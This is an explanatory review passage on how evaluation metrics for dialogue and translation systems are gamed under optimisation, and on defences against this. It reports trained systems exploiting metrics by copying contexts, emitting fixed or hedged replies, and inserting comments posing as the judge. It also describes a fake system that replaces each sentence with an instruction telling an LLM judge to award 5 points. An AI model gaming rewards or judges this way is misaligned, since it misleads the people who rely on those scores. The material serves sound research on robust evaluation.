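Sai and colleagues had searched existing tweets for replies that ADEM scored highly. Deriu and colleagues instead trained a neural dialogue system, Blenderbot, to generate high-scoring replies. Blenderbot replies to a context, the metric scores the reply, and reinforcement learning makes replies that score better than expected more likely.

The researchers used six scores as rewards: the complete USR, its context score, its masked-word score, MAUDE, ATT and BlenderLM. ATT estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the reply, and BlenderLM is a score from Blenderbot's own language model. For each score, they trained Blenderbot on DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat, with ten runs of 7,500 updates each. They kept only the run with the highest score, so the results show what this training can produce but not how often it does so.

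In all 18 combinations, Blenderbot ended up with one of three strategies:

- **Copying** (three cases). With USR as the reward on PersonaChat, the system put "i've always wanted to" in front of a copy of the conversation, which in one case was about 25 people sharing three toilets.
- **A fixed reply** (13 cases). With MAUDE on DailyDialog, the system answered 99% of contexts with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE gave this reply 0.99 out of 1 in a business conversation that had nothing to do with cars.
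- **A template** (two cases). With USR on DailyDialog, the system wrote "i'm not sure if i'd like to", copied some words from the context, and promised to let the other person know.

The second label is sometimes loose. With BlenderLM on PersonaChat, the most common reply made up only about 1% of the output.

Deriu and colleagues then applied each strategy to the test conversations and scored the results. They also scored plain copies of the context. The averages on DailyDialog were:

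| Reward | Blenderbot before training | People | Copied context | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 4.95 | 7.90 | 9.43 | 7.09 (template) |
| Context score | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| Masked-word score | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed reply) |
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed reply) |
| BlenderLM | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed reply) |
| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed reply) |

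Copying scores higher than human replies on every measure except ATT, even though the full USR metric had agreed fairly well with human ratings of ordinary replies from the same dataset.

The figures for human replies may contain an error, because for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues they are identical to those of a BERT-based retrieval system on five of the six scores. This hardly weakens the comparison, since human raters gave that system's replies almost the same marks as the human ones, close to the maximum. The PersonaChat figures don't have this problem, and copying also gets a higher USR score than human replies there, 8.93 against 7.51.

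### Why copying pays under USR

Deriu and colleagues' version of USR has two parts, the context score and the masked-word score. Their published averages for people, Blenderbot and copying fit this formula almost exactly on all three datasets:

USR ≈ 1.09 + 6.15 × context score + 2.72 × masked-word score

On DailyDialog, copying scores 1.52 points higher than human replies. In the formula, 0.43 of this gap comes from the context score and 1.09 from the masked-word score. On PersonaChat, the context scores are almost equal, so the whole advantage comes from the masked-word score.

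When a reply copies a line from the context, the masked-word score rises because every hidden word still appears in the context, where the language model can use it. The context score is high because the copied line matches the conversation perfectly, and the random replies used in training did not train the classifier to penalise repetition.

### Where the learned strategies fell short

The learned strategies scored below people in three of the 18 cases: USR on DailyDialog and on Empathetic Dialogues, and MAUDE on PersonaChat. In the last two, the trained system scored above people, but the simple rule that the researchers extracted from it did not. On Empathetic Dialogues, the system averaged 8.67, people 7.61 and the extracted template 7.24. On PersonaChat, the extracted rule was a single fixed reply.

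On DailyDialog, even the system trained to maximise USR reached only 7.65. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the complete USR may be more resistant to exploitation than its parts. But plain copying scores 9.43, so training had missed a much better strategy. Reinforcement learning can miss better strategies because the system tries fewer alternatives as it becomes more certain of one kind of reply. In one plotted run, the share of identical replies rose from zero to 94%. A failed attempt to exploit a metric is therefore weak evidence that the metric is robust.

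### Searching for the best output without a reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that all reference-free metrics share this weakness. Such a metric M computes its score from an input x and an output y. A system that has to produce y already has x, so it can look for the output with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax M(x, y), taken over all possible outputs y

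In this sense, the metric is a generation model, with ŷ as its output. Other systems score well if their outputs resemble ŷ, and a system that writes something better than ŷ is penalised for the difference. A system cannot run this search with a reference-based metric, because it does not have the human text when it produces its output.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on translation and summarisation. Finding the exact best output would take too long, so they used approximations:

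- Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so they let that model translate.
- COMET-QE is trained on human ratings of translations. They generated several good candidates with another system and kept the one with the highest score.
- QuestEval generates questions from an article and its summary and checks whether each text answers the other's questions. They built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most.

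These outputs got the highest score in every language pair and on both sets of summaries. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But many of the outputs were average or worse on reference-based metrics. In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means "tomcat", and the Prism-src translation says he has a "powerful cat". It scores −0.4, higher than the correct human translation, which scores −1.6.

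One experiment tested whether a metric favours outputs like its own by using the metric's output, ŷ, in place of a human reference and measuring each system's similarity to it. Across translation systems, this similarity had an average Pearson correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE scores. Across summarisation systems, the average correlation with QuestEval scores was 0.88.

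High correlations alone do not prove that the metrics are biased. If ŷ is a fairly good translation, better systems will resemble it more, so an accurate metric would also produce high correlations. The scores for human references are stronger evidence of bias. Prism-src and QuestEval rated them below the output of many systems, and for German to English, only one system scored lower than the human translations. Deutsch and colleagues did not collect new human ratings, so their evidence that the optimised outputs are poor depends on other automatic metrics.

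### Does the argument apply to dialogue?

The first step of Deutsch and colleagues' argument applies directly to dialogue, although they did not test it there. USR, UniEval and an LLM judge without a reference all score a reply using information that the dialogue system also has. A system could therefore generate twenty replies, score them all and send the highest-scoring one, without any training.

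It is less certain that a metric favours systems similar to its own model. Mehri and Eskenazi had a similar worry about retrieval systems that resemble USR's classifier, but a direct test in Deriu and colleagues' results points the other way. BlenderLM uses Blenderbot's language model, yet it gave Blenderbot's replies the lowest average of any system on all three datasets. Differences between versions of the model or in how Blenderbot selects words could explain this. In dialogue, the highest-scoring output may also be unlike anything a normal system writes, since a copied context is not an attempt at a reply, whereas the translation with the cat is at least an attempt at translating.

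Deutsch and colleagues mainly recommend collecting references instead, but this suits dialogue poorly because one context can have many good replies. *RADE* (2023), a dialogue metric that cites Deutsch and colleagues, combines the two approaches by giving a trained scorer the reference as a benchmark for judging the reply.

Deutsch and colleagues still recommend reference-free scores for diagnosis, for example to flag translations that need correcting, as long as no one makes a higher score the goal. USR's component scores could be used this way. On DailyDialog, the average masked-word score is 0.41 for human replies and 0.81 for replies that copy the context. A developer whose new system scores 0.8 should therefore suspect repetition, even though a higher score is supposed to mean a better reply.

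The score also becomes less trustworthy the more heavily a developer optimises for it. Comparing two ordinary versions of a chatbot gives little opportunity to exploit a flaw in the metric. Picking the best of fifty versions gives more, and training on the metric for thousands of updates gives far more.

### Reference-based metrics can fail too

A system can't calculate the highest-scoring output for a single input without seeing the reference, but training can still find an output that scores well on average. The string of ten common tokens that beat a neural network on F-1 is a simple example.

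Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found a more extreme case. BLEURT is a BERT-based metric, trained on human ratings, that compares a translation with a reference. After training on BLEURT scores, an English–German system translated many different sentences into versions of the same clumsy praise for a hotel's location and staff. The two most common versions accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 even when the reference was just "123". Hotel reviews were common in the system's training data, which probably made such sentences easy to find.

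Training on BLEU or BERTScore did not cause a collapse of this kind. But training on BLEU did not raise the English–German system's BLEU score, and BERTScore rose by less than 1%. The starting system had already been selected by its BLEU score, and training considered only 12 candidate translations at a time. The result therefore shows only that these metrics were hard to exploit in this set-up.

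### Training on an LLM judge's scores

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), training went wrong even though the LLM judge also had the reference. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations, which were split into 76,052 training examples. The same model served as the judge.

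The system wrote 16 replies to each context. The judge compared each one with the real human reply and gave it up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for including all the information. Training then made the replies that scored above their group's average more likely. One version of the system wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and another replied directly.

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without. Two people then compared 100 replies from each system with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. Replies from the systems trained on the judge's scores never won.

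| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Share of comparisons won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The systems produced long monologues, repeated recent turns word for word, confirmed details unnecessarily and asked superfluous questions. Some replies listed several possible answers in parentheses. This can raise the score because a reply with five different answers is more likely to include the information in the real reply, and neither criterion directly penalises the other four. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the system learned others.

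The researchers had checked the judge, Qwen, beforehand. Ratings from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, correlated with human ratings at more than 0.5 on both criteria, and Qwen's ratings correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. These figures are weaker support than they seem, because if both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's ratings and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which the researchers considered too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge might therefore have delayed the problem, but they did not test whether training would have found other tricks that work on Claude.

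The alternative they propose is to maximise the probability that the model gives to the real reply. Without reasoning, this is ordinary training on human conversations. With reasoning, the probability of a reply y to a context x depends on every line of reasoning z that the model might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The sum has far too many terms to calculate, so Gandhi and colleagues maximise the average of log p(y | x, z) over sampled reasoning, which is never higher than log p(y | x). For example, if two equally likely lines of reasoning give the real reply probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the average logarithm is −1.61, which is lower than the logarithm of the average probability, −1.39. Training rewards reasoning that makes the real reply more probable, and it also makes the model better at predicting that reply from its reasoning.

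A model cannot do well on this objective by always giving the same reply. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so a model that puts most of its probability on one stock reply has little left for the many other replies people give.

The log-probabilities in the table favour the models that trained on them, so the human comparisons are better evidence. In those comparisons, training on real replies clearly did better than training on the judge's scores. With only 100 replies per system, the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% is too small to show that reasoning helps. The objective also teaches a model to imitate people whether or not they reply well, so if the people in the data are dull or rude, the model will learn to be too.

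### Defences against gaming

One defence is to train the metric on attacks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* to build ATT, the metric that gave copied contexts low scores. They trained a generator to fool the metric, retrained the metric on the results of this and all earlier attacks, and started again with a fresh generator. After about 30 rounds, the metric's accuracy stayed above 75% on every earlier attack, and it recognised copied turns 97% of the time.

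Deriu and colleagues found fixed replies that ATT scored far above human ones. On Empathetic Dialogues, a reply containing "I felt SO SO ASHAmed of myself" scored 0.73, compared with 0.12 for human replies. ATT was trained on Reddit, and on DailyDialog and PersonaChat it gave even human replies scores close to zero, so its low scores for copying on those datasets may not be good evidence that it can detect copying.

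**Combining metrics** makes an exploit harder to find, because a bad reply has to score well on all of them. When Yan and colleagues trained the English–German system on both BLEURT and BERTScore, the repeated hotel reviews disappeared.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, tested combinations of metrics on systems that correct grammar. They built four fake systems, each designed to exploit one kind of metric. One changed every sentence to "The weather is mild." Another replaced every sentence with an instruction telling an LLM judge to award 5 points. They then ranked these four and ten real systems by their average rank across several metrics. Most of the fakes ranked near the bottom, but one came fifth of 14 when they averaged absolute scores, and another came sixth when they used pairwise comparisons. None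 of the fakes was designed to exploit the combination, so a system trained to maximise it might rank higher.

Combining metrics also helps only if they have different flaws. On DailyDialog, copying scores higher than human replies on USR, MAUDE and BlenderLM, so an average of those three would still reward copying.

Developers cannot rely on a second metric to reveal that they have exploited the first. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied translation systems that use a metric to choose among 20 candidate translations. Choosing with COMET, a learned metric, raised the COMET score for English-to-Chinese translation from 87.2 to 88.4, while a measure of character overlap fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Scores from related metrics were inflated too, and LLM judges had the same problem.

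Pombal and colleagues propose replacing the inflated score with a predicted one. They predict it from the system's scores on other metrics, using the relationship between those scores and the metric in systems that did not use it. This method ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It makes the evaluation more reliable but does not stop training from making a system worse.

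**Penalties during training** address that problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to reply to patients in counselling conversations. The reward came from a model that had learned which replies clinical psychologists prefer. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent replies and could add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward seemed to encourage. An LLM judge then checked every new reply for the listed habits, and the system received

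reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark for mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many finished with a question offering two options. With penalties, MindEval peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The largest gain was on the part of the benchmark that rates natural, unrepetitive language, which is close to what many of the penalties target. The other four parts had smaller but consistent gains. The benchmark results do not show whether patients or psychologists would prefer the new replies.

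Two other obvious remedies failed in the same study. In one, the system talked with a simulated patient for several turns, so that the reward model could detect when it repeated itself. In the other, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs of replies that illustrated the bad habits. In both cases, the MindEval score rose and then fell as before. After the retraining, the system developed mostly different bad habits. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs (78.5% and 78.6%), so that test did not reveal the problem.

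Another approach is to have a second model challenge the answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a system trained on an ordinary judge's scores learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or its opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. With debate, the judge's accuracy remained stable. The exploits included mathematical shortcuts that an opponent can refute. In casual conversation, an opponent could point out that a reply copies the context, but would have less evidence against a reply that was merely bland.
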